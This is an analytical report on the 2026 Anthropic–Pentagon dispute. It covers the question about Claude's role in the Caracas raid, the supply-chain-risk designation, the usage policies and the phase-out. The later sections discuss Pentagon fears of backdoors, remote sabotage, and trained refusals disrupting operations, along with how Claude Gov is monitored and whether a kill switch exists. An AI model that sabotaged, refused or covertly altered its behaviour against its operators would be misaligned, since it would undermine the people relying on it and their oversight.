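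News reports at the time also attributed the orders to the contract dispute. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) described them as the end of a bitter argument over whether the company could forbid using its tools for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) gave the same cause.

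### The Michael memo

Michael dated his memo 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received his letter on 4 March. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) wrote in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the administration was "following through with its threat". The memo is therefore good evidence of the reasons the Pentagon was prepared to defend, but weaker evidence of Hegseth's motives the week before.

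In the memo, Michael wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. He argued that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors. He described the same fears of failure and sabotage on All-In, but in the memo he based them on Anthropic's hostility in general.

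He then described how, in his view, Anthropic had gone from a "potentially manageable" matter to an "unacceptable national security threat". He wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on terms that would constrain the Pentagon more than the law does, and rose further when the company claimed "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He accused Anthropic of exploiting the talks for publicity in their last weeks and becoming increasingly hostile in the press. Finally, he wrote, its leaders questioned the use of Claude in "our warfighting systems" during active military operations.

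Michael's wording in the memo suggests that the inquiry, the last item in his list, was an afterthought rather than the climax. He wrote that the contract terms and the approval role each "increased" the risk, while the questioning "compounded" a hostile posture that already existed. He also placed the whole escalation within the contract negotiation. He gave the inquiry one sentence, which doesn't name Palantir or Maduro. Secrecy is a poor explanation for this, because he talked freely about both in interviews published four days later. If he had thought the inquiry was his best evidence that Anthropic might interfere with an operation, he would probably have explained why in the memo.

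In a declaration of 24 March, Michael traced his complaint about an approval role to a negotiating meeting on 4 December 2025. He stated that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. Michael evidently took this to mean that officers might have to wait on a phone call to a supplier. The Northern District of California treated the statement as an offer to make exceptions, and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other say in operations.

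On either reading, he had a reason a month before the raid to worry about Anthropic's place in military operations, so Anthropic's question cannot have been the origin of his fear. His alarm in January is also easier to believe, because a question about the raid would have sounded to him like the beginning of what he already feared.

### Whether the inquiry triggered the break

Michael said on All-In that the inquiry made the Pentagon's leaders see how much they depended on Claude. In Ma's summary, he also made the broader claim that this realization "ultimately led to their dramatic schism".

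There is decent evidence for the narrower claim. The Pentagon did depend on Claude, and Michael gave a specific account of whom he told and how they reacted. Officials had also linked the inquiry to the worsening relationship in February, before there was any designation to defend, so Michael did not make up the story for the lawsuit. It is less clear that the leaders had failed to notice the dependence before, because the Pentagon itself had put Claude on its classified networks without a comparable model alongside it.

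Several people briefed on the matter told Albergotti that the exchange with Palantir led to a rupture between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which supports the broader claim. "Briefed" suggests that they heard of it secondhand, and some may have been repeating the opinion of Michael or his colleagues. Still, Hegseth thought the inquiry important enough to raise with Amodei in person.

But Anthropic and the Pentagon had been at odds since the autumn over "all lawful uses", a demand that had nothing to do with Venezuela. Albergotti recalled that Anthropic had also upset Trump administration officials the previous May by lobbying against a bill to stop states from regulating AI, and again in September by turning down contractors who worked with federal law enforcement and wanted to use its models for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Gioino cited an Axios report that defence officials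 had been looking to pick a fight with the company for some time. Officials who were already hostile to Anthropic were likely to take even an innocent question badly.

The timing fits the broader claim only loosely. If the conversation took place in the first half of January, at least four weeks passed before the Pentagon publicly threatened to end the relationship, and Michael and Amodei kept negotiating throughout. The threat did come within days of Amodei's 12 February interview with the New York Times about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and of the Wall Street Journal's 13 February story about the raid.

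The Northern District of California concluded in August that the government had acted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. If so, the company's statements in the press were the decisive cause. But a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September, Reuters reported. A simpler explanation for the delay is that the Pentagon had no replacement for Claude on its classified networks, which gave it good reason to keep talking to Anthropic even if its leaders were furious in January.

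The terms the Pentagon would have accepted are more telling. On 24 February Hegseth offered to drop his threats if Anthropic accepted one contract term. On the morning of 4 March, two days after describing Anthropic as a hostile party, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". If Anthropic's question had convinced Hegseth and Michael that the company would fail them in an operation, new wording would not have reassured them.

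In Michael's defense, a clause permitting all lawful uses would have directly addressed one of his fears by removing Anthropic's contractual grounds for objecting to another raid. It would not have prevented a guardrail from causing a refusal or stopped a rogue developer. The willingness to sign in March therefore suggests that Michael took the contractual danger much more seriously than the technical ones, whatever he wrote in the memo.

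The break would probably have come without the inquiry. Hegseth's memorandum gave the department 180 days, until early July, to write the clause into its contracts, and Anthropic gave no sign of abandoning the two restrictions. If there had been an inquiry but no dispute over terms, the Pentagon would probably have done no more than make a sharp telephone call and look for a second supplier. The inquiry most likely hastened the break and made officials angrier. It may also have influenced the form the break took, since the Pentagon could have let the contracts lapse instead, but the memo gives little support for that.

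### The phase-out

On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer told the department to remove Anthropic's products from all its systems and networks within 180 days. The ban also covered defence contractors' work for the department. This was awkward because the United States was by then at war with Iran and the military was using Claude to help identify potential targets, according to Ma. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in mid-March that it would take more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products used in those operations (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

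Some parts of the military moved faster. On 20 March, Colonel Arlon Smith of the US Marine Corps said in an interview that his service would not use Claude in Palantir's Maven Smart System. He cited the department's guidance as the reason, Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*.

Michael told reporters that by 10 September, shortly after the 180 days had run out, about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. He expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He said Maven and the other Palantir work had switched "months ago". The route through which the raid probably used Claude was therefore among the first to close. The August ruling in Anthropic's favour did not prevent the change, because the judge had left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers.

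Michael also said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either (Vincent). He had pushed for the change, so he was unlikely to criticize it. One official told Vincent anonymously that they still paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems. That complaint was mostly about the limits of GenAI.mil, which offered no way to build AI agents, so it is weak evidence of how the models compare on classified networks.

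On 11 October, Sankar of Palantir said on the CBS programme Face the Nation that the replacement was complete. By then the Pentagon was using models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which anyone can download and run, and application developers could choose among them (Stan). This is close to the redundancy Michael had asked for in March, except that it leaves out Anthropic.

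Sankar had an interest in describing the move as painless, because his company sells the software the models run in and he credits its commercial growth to the ease of switching models. If he was right that operations did not suffer, either Claude was less indispensable than officials believed in the winter, or its competitors caught up during the months-long phase-out.

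## Whether the question was an objection

Pentagon officials took the question as disapproval, and many journalists later described it that way. But the Anthropic executive might have asked for other reasons, such as to learn what had happened, how well Claude had worked, or whether the military had followed the usage policy.

### What the executive could have meant

The wordings in this table are invented. Nobody has published the executive's actual words, and these are not guesses at them.

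| Purpose | Invented wording | What a listener could fairly infer |
|---|---|---|
| To get information | "Was Claude running in your software during the Caracas raid?" | The speaker doesn't know and would like to. The question reveals no attitude to the raid. |
| To check performance | "Did Claude give anyone slow or wrong answers that night?" | The speaker assumes that the military used Claude and wants it to work well. |
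| To check compliance | "Did anything Claude did in the raid fall outside our usage policy?" | Anthropic takes its terms seriously and may complain if the answer is yes. |
| To express disapproval | "We aren't comfortable with Claude helping in a raid where people died." | The speaker objects to this use and may try to prevent another like it. |

A compliance check is not an objection, but it is the kind of question closest to one. If Palantir answers that the military stayed within the policy, the question is resolved, even if the person asking dislikes the raid. An objection to the raid would remain after that answer. An official who thinks suppliers should have no say in operations might resent the check and the objection equally, but only the objection is a complaint about the raid.

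Depending on the tone, "Was Claude part of that?" can be idle curiosity or an accusation, so even a transcript might not settle what the executive meant.

At a hearing on 30 July, Rita Lin, the judge in Anthropic's case in the Northern District of California, tried to find out whether the question was an objection. Parloff (2026) covered the hearing live for the legal site Lawfare in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. According to his notes, Lin asked what the question was, since the court papers did not explain it. James Harlow, the government's lawyer, replied that the wording was not suitable for the public record, but that the executive had questioned the propriety of the use, meaning whether it was right to use Anthropic's technology in the operation. Lin then asked whether the record ruled out a question like "is it a good idea to use the product in this situation?", which could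 simply be about reliability, and Harlow said that it did.

Lin disagreed in her August ruling for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. She found that nothing in the administrative record, the documents the government filed as the basis for its decision, showed whether the executive doubted Claude's ability to do the work, thought the use immoral or illegal, or had some other concern. The government had filed the entire record publicly, so the wording was not in a sealed part of it. Harlow, a lawyer, may have described the question accurately, but the record did not contain the words he was describing.

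Michael also used the word "propriety" in his sworn declaration. It can mean that a use is morally right or only that the rules allow it. In his memo of 2 March, Michael stressed that Anthropic's existing terms "clearly permitted" the use, which is a more natural reply to someone who asked whether the terms allowed it than to someone who thought the raid was wrong. Harlow warned of a "corporate moral judgment" that Anthropic might build into a later model. The government's description therefore seems to have shifted from something like a compliance check in March to a moral objection in July, though the government disclosed no new evidence about the conversation.

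### From "asked" to "raised concerns"

The first news reports, including the Wall Street Journal's as relayed by SAN, said Anthropic had asked a question. On 15 February, Axios reported that a senior administration official had suggested Anthropic disapproved, and it quoted Anthropic's denial, so readers could tell the reported question from the official's interpretation.

*The Cost of Conscience*, a commentary published by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights on 19 February 2026, cited Axios for its claim that Anthropic had contacted Palantir "to raise concerns" about the raid. It wrongly placed the contact after the Journal's story. It also misread Anthropic's denial as saying that the company had talked to Palantir about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, when that part of the statement was about Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon. The commentary acknowledged that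 the exact nature of the conversation with Palantir was unconfirmed.

Two days later, Gioino wrote at the start of her Fortune article that Anthropic had "reportedly raised concerns" about the use of Claude in the raid. Further down, she cited The Hill's report of a question that the Palantir executive took as disapproval. The headline credited Amodei with a "principled stand" against the use of his company's tools "for warlike purposes". He had taken a stand on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the article gave no evidence that he had taken one on the raid.

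Pirate Wires (2026) also went beyond the evidence on 24 February, when it wrote that Anthropic "is concerned" that the military had used Claude outside its terms of service. It attributed this to "the reporting so far", then cited the Journal's account of a question and a general statement by Anthropic that every customer must follow its policies, neither of which shows that Anthropic suspected a violation.

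Axios also changed its wording. Its report on Hegseth's meeting with Amodei on 24 February referred to "the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic raised concerns" with Palantir. Nine days earlier, the official it cited had alleged only that Anthropic asked a question that implied possible disapproval. Hegseth may have made the accusation in stronger terms than the official, or Axios may have shortened it.

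Other retellings added details. IBTimes UK's *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation* described a phone call in which the executive asked about an operation "that ended with people being shot". The mention of the shooting appears to come from the official's explanation to Axios of why Anthropic might disapprove. Including it in the executive's question makes the question sound like a reproach.

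Asia Times (2026) went further in a March commentary, claiming that Anthropic "pushed back at Palantir" in February, demanding that Claude not be used for surveillance of Americans or for lethal operations, and "demanded to know" how the military was using Claude. Asia Times cites nobody for these demands and gets the date of the inquiry wrong. It also says that Anthropic had no security clearances, although the company held a Top Secret clearance.

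The wording did not simply become stronger over time, since more careful accounts appeared throughout the same weeks. Bloomberg Government reported on 23 February that Anthropic "had questions" and that it was the Pentagon that "had grown concerned". Scientific American kept to "ask whether". After the 24 February meeting, Fox News attributed both the question and the suggestion of disapproval to the Pentagon. According to Ma, Michael still said in March that Anthropic had "asked", although he had good reason to describe the exchange in stronger terms.

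Little evidence supported the stronger wording. Albergotti's report on 17 February that the Palantir executive had an impression of disapproval gave later writers some basis for "concerns", but Albergotti attributed the account of the executive's alarm to a Defense Department official. None of the articles that used the word "concerns" cited anyone who had heard the conversation, or any document recording it.

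Part of the confusion probably came from the word "concerns". The official who first described the inquiry, on 13 February, said it had caused "real concerns across the Department of War". Within eight days, writers were attributing the concerns to Anthropic. This version sounded plausible because Anthropic did have well-known concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons. It also suited both Anthropic's admirers, who could see a company acting on its conscience, and its critics, who could see a supplier trying to interfere in a military operation.

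### The evidence for disapproval

The Palantir executive's impression is the best evidence that Anthropic disapproved, because the executive took part in the conversation and could hear the tone. If the conversation happened at a regular check-in, as Albergotti reported, the executive would also have known what Anthropic usually asked. Someone used to discussing a shared product would be unlikely to tell the Pentagon about a question on slow answers. The Anthropic representative therefore probably said something that went beyond Claude's performance.

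The executive's alarm does not show that the question was an objection, because a compliance check could have alarmed the executive just as much. According to Parloff's notes, Harlow told Lin that Palantir "grew concerned by the mere asking of the question". If so, the alarm is good evidence that Anthropic asked the question but weak evidence of what it meant.

Palantir was also likely to find such a question strange. Albergotti wrote that the company, on principle, does not try to control how the US government uses its technology. An executive who shared that principle might hear a challenge in a question that another software company would consider routine. Palantir also had a commercial reason to warn its customer early about possible trouble with a component of its product. The executive may still have judged Anthropic's attitude correctly, but the public knows of that judgement only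 through a Defense official.

The senior administration official told Axios that "people were shot" during the raid. This is a reason to think Anthropic might have disapproved, but it doesn't report anything the executive said. The official could have drawn the same conclusion from almost any question about the raid, including one about software errors.

It is also a doubtful account of Anthropic's views. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, his public refusal of 26 February, Amodei (2026) listed operational planning and cyber operations among the military uses of Claude he was defending. He called partially autonomous weapons "vital to the defense of democracy" and wrote that fully autonomous ones might eventually prove critical too. A company with these views doesn't object to a military operation merely because soldiers fire their weapons. It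 could still object to this raid as unlawful, but the official suggested a different objection.

Amodei's staff did not necessarily share his views. Axios reported "internal disquiet" among Anthropic's engineers about working with the Pentagon, citing one unnamed source familiar with it. Albergotti described renewed activism in Silicon Valley over the government's use of its products. These reports make it more likely that somebody at Anthropic disliked the raid, but they don't connect the engineers to the inquiry, and Axios' source was describing unease about military work in general.

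Staff unease could also explain the inquiry even if the executive had no objection. If employees had asked managers whether Claude was used in Caracas, an executive might have asked Palantir so that they could be answered. There is no direct evidence of this, but the report of disquiet is as consistent with it as with the idea that the executive was passing on the engineers' disapproval.

### Amodei's January email and the released correspondence

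Amodei's email to the Pentagon on 15 January is the earliest evidence on the other side. He wrote it within two weeks of the raid, before the press reports and the Pentagon's public threats. In it, he explained the guardrails that Anthropic proposed for a new contract. He wrote that they came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave", including their failure modes, and did not second-guess the department's expertise in running operations.

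The email shows how Amodei wanted the Pentagon to understand Anthropic's role. He presented the restrictions as limits on what Claude could do reliably, and left judgements about operations to the military. If Anthropic's leadership was complaining about the raid then, he either didn't know or was being misleading. But he was negotiating with an important customer, which gave him a reason to sound deferential, and an executive could have spoken to Palantir without consulting him. The email is therefore modest evidence that the company did not object, and little evidence of what the executive thought.

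The court released the wider correspondence between Amodei and Michael on 30 June 2026, and the press covered it over the following days. In *Anthropic*, an article for the technology site The Next Web, Constantin (2026) described the emails as a dispute over whether an AI company could bar the military from using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The emails Lin quoted in her account of the negotiations do not mention the raid.

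At 10:27 p.m. on 15 February, the day Axios reported the Pentagon's threat to cut ties, Amodei wrote to Michael that "some of our intent may have gotten lost". He blamed "the back and forth on legal language", so he was writing about contract drafts, though out of context the line could pass for an apology for a misunderstood question about the raid. Internal Tech Emails' *Anthropic and Dario Amodei* (2026), a newsletter issue that reprints correspondence from court cases, includes the opening of the email.

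The other passage may be connected to the inquiry. According to the Northern District of California, both men complained about "noise" in the news coverage, and Amodei was displeased by public statements from "senior administration officials". Axios had described its source on the inquiry as a senior administration official, so Amodei may well have had that story in mind. His displeasure would fit his later denials, but it would not show what the executive had asked.

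The emails up to the designation were also part of the administrative record, in which Lin found no explanation of the question. So even if one of them mentions the raid, it does not establish that Anthropic objected. The lack of an email establishing this is mildly surprising if Michael believed in January that Anthropic had condemned a military operation, because he was already writing to its chief executive about how the military could use Claude. He may have preferred to raise such a sensitive matter in person or by telephone.

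### The assurance in February

The raid came up at the meeting on 24 February, where Hegseth raised the claim about Palantir and Amodei denied it. According to Axios, Hegseth also said he would not let any company object to individual uses. Amodei, who did not claim that right in Axios's account, replied that Anthropic's restrictions had never stopped the Pentagon from doing its work or caused a problem for anyone in the field.

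Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), which the company filed in April in its other lawsuit, describes the same meeting without mentioning the raid. It adds that Hegseth said he "would love to work with" Anthropic. Anthropic had little reason to bring up the accusation, so the omission doesn't contradict Axios.

Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to the military's use of its tools in that situation. The Northern District of California found this undisputed and said it happened before the government's actions of 27 February, but did not give an exact date. He probably said it at the meeting. The court cited the paragraph of Heck's declaration that immediately follows those it cited for the meeting. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, also said at the July hearing that the company had assured Hegseth in person that it had no interest in interfering in such operations.

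In February, Amodei denied that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, which was a claim about a past conversation between other people. He also said that Anthropic had no objection. That was a statement of the company's position, on which he could speak with authority, and it could be true even if his denial was mistaken. The assurance is "undisputed" only in the sense that the government accepted that Amodei gave it, but did not necessarily believe it.

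Amodei repeated the position publicly on 26 February, writing that Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations "nor attempted to limit use of our technology in an ...". The second part distinguishes a rule set in advance, such as the ban on fully autonomous weapons, from a veto over one mission. Making the claim publicly was a risk, because the Palantir executive or the Pentagon could have answered by publishing the executive's actual words, which neither has done.

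But the statement was also part of a campaign to keep Anthropic's military business, which gave Amodei a strong reason to describe his company as cooperative. The same is true of *Where things stand with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), published on 5 March. In it, he wrote that the company's "only concerns" had been its two exceptions, which related to "high-level usage areas" and not to operational decisions. This is consistent with the other statement, but it isn't independent evidence.

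An angry memo that Amodei sent his employees on 27 February also suggests that the question was not an objection. He sent it hours after the Pentagon said it would sever ties. The Information published it on 4 March, and he apologized for its tone the next day. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, he wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had supported AI regulation and had held to its red lines. He was writing for colleagues and was plainly not trying to placate the government. If he had thought that Anthropic was being punished for opposing the raid, the memo would have been a natural place to say so, but the reasons the court quotes do not include it.

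### What the assurance leaves open

Amodei's assurance is good evidence of Anthropic's official position in late February, but it cannot establish what an executive meant in January or what the person at Palantir heard. The executive may have disliked the raid and spoken without authority. Anthropic's leaders may instead have had doubts in January and dropped them once the Pentagon threatened the company. Or the executive may have asked an innocent question in a disapproving tone, in which case both companies could be describing the exchange honestly.

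At the July hearing, according to Parloff's notes, Mongan asked Lin to assume that the government's account of the question was correct, rather than relying on the earlier denials. He argued that the question still did not make Anthropic an adversary. He then described it as a question from a single executive to a third party, and said there was no evidence that anyone had tried to interfere with the operation. Lawyers often accept an opponent's facts for the sake of argument, so this was not an admission, but it was closer to acknowledging the conversation than the company's February statement that the account was "false".

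Most likely, the Anthropic executive asked about Claude's part in the raid, perhaps including whether it complied with the usage policy, and the Palantir executive took the question as disapproval. The Anthropic executive may well have personally disapproved, and the Palantir executive's reaction is a reason to take that possibility seriously. It is much less likely that Anthropic objected as a company. Its chief executive disclaimed any objection before the government acted, and Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop the use its executive had questioned. That last point is weak evidence, though, because the raid was already over when the executive asked.

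## Whether the raid was a permitted use of Claude

The Pentagon used Claude under a different policy from Anthropic's public usage policy, one that allowed much of what the public policy forbids. The Pentagon held that the military had stayed within that policy, and according to one report, so did Anthropic. Press coverage often noted that the public policy forbids using Claude for violence, weapons development or surveillance, and some of it suggested that the raid had broken the rules. Pirate Wires added that the public terms also ruled out most of the department's other work.

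### The public policy

The public policy in force on 3 January 2026 took effect on 15 September 2025, the date announced in Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* (2025). ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks companies' terms, listed that version as still current on 6 March. A new version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* (2026).

The weapons clause in force in January, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, barred people from producing, modifying, designing or illegally acquiring weapons, and from developing ways to weaponize or deliver them. It did not cover soldiers firing weapons they already had. Today's policy bans operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", which would seem to settle the matter against the military, but the January clause did not contain those words.

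The rules on violence and surveillance are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) prohibited facilitating "any act of violence or intimidation" against people or property. It also prohibited tracking a person's location without consent, including for "battlefield management applications". The November 2026 *Usage Policy* has almost the same rules, so the version in force between the two very probably had them too. Bombing Caracas was an act of violence on any ordinary reading, and Maduro had not agreed to be tracked.

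Calling the raid law enforcement, as the Trump administration did, would not have made it a permitted use of Claude. The 2024 text barred nearly all official law-enforcement uses, except back-office work and searches for missing persons. The 2026 text bars using Claude to make or suggest decisions to arrest or detain someone. A private security firm that planned such a raid with Claude would have broken the public usage policy in several ways.

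However, the public policy allows exceptions. Both texts let Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, if Anthropic judges the remaining limits and safeguards adequate. The ConductAtlas summary of the September 2025 version describes the same provision. The public policy therefore cannot show what the Pentagon was allowed to do.

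### The policy for Pentagon work

By June 2024, Anthropic had described its first exceptions in *Expanding access to Claude for government*. Selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorized analysis of foreign intelligence, for example to identify covert influence campaigns or to warn of possible military activities in time for diplomacy to prevent them. All other restrictions remained, including those on "the design or use of weapons" and on malicious cyber operations. Under these terms, much of what Claude might have done in the raid would have been doubtful, because helping to carry out an attack is very different from warning diplomats of one.

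Anthropic had loosened its terms for Pentagon work considerably by the time of the raid. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, as of January 2026, the policy permitted activities including foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some kinds of intelligence collection. Like every earlier version for the Pentagon, it prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* says the company worked with the Pentagon on the changes and that the department had previously agreed to both restrictions.

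The Pentagon's platform partners had themselves agreed to the looser policy. That matters for Palantir because the public policy's clause about "governmental customers" might not seem to cover a private company.

On 3 January, the Pentagon's use of Claude was subject to more than the two restrictions that later became famous. Those two became famous because they were still in dispute after Anthropic gave up most of its limits during the talks over "all lawful uses". A source told Axios in February that the existing policy had "additional restrictions", but none of the published accounts of the raid lists them.

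### How the policies apply to possible tasks

Claude's role in the raid has not been disclosed, so the tasks in this table are only possibilities. The middle column shows whether each task is permitted for an ordinary customer who has no exceptions.

| Possible task | Public policy | Policy for Pentagon work |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising intelligence on Venezuelan defences | Doubtful, because it would help an attack | Allowed |
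| Analysing satellite images of Maduro's compound | Forbidden if it served to track him or manage the battle | Allowed |
| Gathering new information on Maduro's movements | Forbidden | Probably allowed |
| Planning routes and timing | Forbidden as help with violence | Almost certainly allowed |
| Helping with a cyberattack on the power grid | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Proposing bombing targets for an officer to approve | Forbidden as help with violence | Unclear |
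| Choosing and attacking targets with no human decision | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Searching Americans' messages in bulk for Maduro's contacts | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Intelligence analysis is the most clearly permitted use, since the court named it among the permitted activities and the military had used Claude for it before. Following Maduro would not have been mass surveillance of Americans, because he was one foreign leader in a foreign capital. According to a source in Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*, the limit agencies ran into was on domestic surveillance. The only doubt is about collection, because the policy permitted only "certain" kinds. Sorting messages that an agency has already intercepted is analysis, but choosing whose messages to intercept next may count as collection.

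The court did not mention planning, but it was only giving examples. Amodei had defended operational planning as a military use of Claude in his February refusal, and on 5 March Anthropic said it was "very proud" of supporting "frontline warfighters" with such work. Anthropic probably would not have said this about a use that its own contract forbade, though the contract itself would be better evidence.

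The two policies differ most sharply on cyberattacks. The electricity in Caracas went out during the raid, and Trump later suggested that US forces had cut it deliberately, according to IBTimes UK. No report connects Claude to the blackout. If Claude had helped with a cyberattack that caused it, the policy for ordinary customers would have prohibited that use under its explicit ban on disrupting power grids, but the Pentagon's policy would have permitted it as an offensive operation.

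Proposing targets is the hardest case. The restriction on lethal autonomous warfare would not apply if an officer reviewed Claude's suggestions and then ordered the strike. One of the additional restrictions might have applied, especially since the 2024 exceptions had kept the ban on using weapons. How carefully the officer reviewed the suggestions would also matter. An officer who approved forty targets in a minute would have made the decision in form only, and the published descriptions of the policy do not specify how much human judgement Anthropic required. By March the military was using Claude to help identify targets in Iran, which suggests that the Pentagon considered this use acceptable. This is weak evidence of Anthropic's view, because the Pentagon had already broken with the company.

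A smaller doubt is whether the raid broke limits on police work, since it ended with an arrest. Anthropic's public limits might have applied if the Pentagon's policy kept any of them. Anthropic turned away federal law-enforcement contractors in September 2025 because of those limits, but neither it nor the Pentagon is known to have raised this point about the raid.

Only the last two tasks in the table would clearly have fallen under one of the two restrictions, and no report suggests that Claude did either task. The uses the press considered most likely, such as processing documents and images, fall well within what the court described.

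### What follows if nobody broke the rules

The source told Axios that Anthropic was confident the military had complied with the existing policy "in all cases". In his memo, Michael called the use "clearly permitted". Agreement between opponents is usually strong evidence, but here each side had a reason to deny a violation. Anthropic would have had to explain why it had failed to prevent one, and the Pentagon would have had to admit breaking its supplier's terms. Still, both knew the terms, and nothing public contradicts their accounts.

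There was no known violation, so it is hard to portray the inquiry as Anthropic enforcing its principles against a customer. If the executive did object to the raid, the objection went beyond the contract, which would support the Pentagon's suspicion that Anthropic wanted more say over operations than its terms gave it. Anthropic's claim that it relied only on limits set in advance is easier to defend if the executive was asking for information.

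The agreement also weakens the Pentagon's case. If the policy clearly permitted the use, Anthropic's restrictions did not hinder US forces in bombing a capital and seizing a president, so the raid is a poor example of the harm those restrictions could do. The new contract terms would also have changed little in a case like this, because Anthropic already had no contractual ground for objecting. Michael could answer that he was worried about the company's attitude, since a supplier that questions a permitted use might later ignore its contract. That fear is coherent, but a supplier willing to ignore its contract could also ignore one that allowed all lawful uses.

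A question about compliance could still be reasonable, even if it turned out that no rule had been broken. The same raid could have been within the policy if Claude summarised reports and outside it if Claude attacked targets on its own, so Anthropic would have to know what Claude did to know whether the Pentagon had kept the rules. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its policy on the Pentagon, and it said publicly that it worked with its partners to ensure compliance.

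Anthropic's confidence in February must also have had some basis. Palantir may have answered the question or given more general assurances, though no account reports an answer. Anthropic is at least as likely to have reasoned that the policy was broad enough to cover anything the military would plausibly have done with Claude. What Anthropic believed in February does not show what the executive knew in January.

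Michael's side could reasonably reply that Anthropic could have checked compliance without asking about a particular mission, for instance by having Palantir certify at regular intervals that no customer had used Claude for a forbidden purpose. Such a certificate would reveal nothing about the Caracas raid, but Anthropic would have to trust Palantir's reading of the rules. That is a real weakness where the rules are unclear, as they may have been on targeting.

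### Compliance and legality

A use of Claude can comply with Anthropic's policy and still be unlawful. Four organisations made a related point in a brief to the California court, filed in support of neither side. They argued that Anthropic's restriction on fully autonomous warfare fails to address the unlawful danger to civilians from semi-autonomous AI, according to Center for Constitutional Rights' *Human Rights & Tech Justice Organizations Urge Court to Take into Account* (2026). Legality can still affect compliance, because the public policy forbids illegal activity and the 2024 exceptions covered only "legally authorized" intelligence analysis. If the Pentagon's version had a similar condition, an unlawful raid might have breached it. But when Anthropic and Michael described the use as compliant or permitted, they were talking about contract terms, not whether it was lawful.

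The legality of the raid is disputed. Under the UN Charter, a state may not use force against another except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorization, though a government can consent to foreign forces on its territory. In US law, the main question is whether the president needed Congress's approval. Hegseth called the operation a "joint military and law enforcement raid", while critics regard it as an unauthorized act of war. None of Anthropic's claims required the California court to decide whether the raid was legal.

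## Whether Anthropic could have seen or stopped the use

Anthropic almost certainly could not see what Claude did in the raid, and it could not have shut Claude down or changed it during the operation. The company shaped Claude's behaviour when it trained the model, and could change that behaviour later only by supplying a new model. A refusal trained into Claude in advance could still have disrupted the raid.

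Most of the evidence comes from a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used in its August ruling. Ramasamy works for one of the parties, so his word alone would be weak evidence. But he was describing the Pentagon's own systems, and the Pentagon offered no evidence against his account. Its lawyers also relied on his description of how the Pentagon tests new models.

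### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic puts three kinds of safeguard on the commercial version of Claude. Those on Claude Gov are looser.

| Safeguard | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Anthropic trains Claude to follow its values and refuse some requests | Claude refuses less often |
| Monitoring | Software detects activity that Anthropic considers harmful and can sometimes intervene | Software records a risk score for each prompt, but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores |
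| Usage policy | The public policy | The looser policy for Pentagon work, which Anthropic cannot enforce by technical means |

Anthropic also cannot see the questions and instructions that Pentagon staff give Claude, so it could not have looked up whether or for what purpose anyone used Claude in the raid. No report identifies the version of Claude used in Caracas, but Ramasamy's statements about access apply to Anthropic's models on Pentagon systems generally.

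Anthropic had to ask somebody to learn whether or how the military had used Claude. Palantir was the obvious choice because it ran the platform and had agreed to the usage policy. How much Palantir's staff could see of a classified operation isn't public, but they were more likely to know than anyone at Anthropic. With a commercial customer, Anthropic's monitoring might have given it some idea of what had happened without asking.

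This makes Anthropic's question less strange but not necessarily proper, because being unable to see secret information doesn't entitle a company to ask for it.

The inquiry also fits Ramasamy's account. If Anthropic could read the Pentagon's prompts, its executive would have had less reason to ask Palantir whether Claude was involved. This supports the account only slightly, because an executive may not know what the company's engineers can see.

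### Shutting down or changing a deployed model

In his declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. That week, government lawyers argued that the Pentagon was "not required to tolerate the risk" to critical systems at such moments. Ramasamy replied that Anthropic had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log in to a Pentagon system, according to *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026).

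His answer makes sense given how the Pentagon runs Claude. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run it. Anthropic supplies the model to the Pentagon or its prime contractor and has no further part in the deployment. The company can cut off a commercial customer who uses Claude through Anthropic's servers, but it can't shut off a copy on the Pentagon's classified network. Anthropic told the appeals court the same thing in April, Axios reported.

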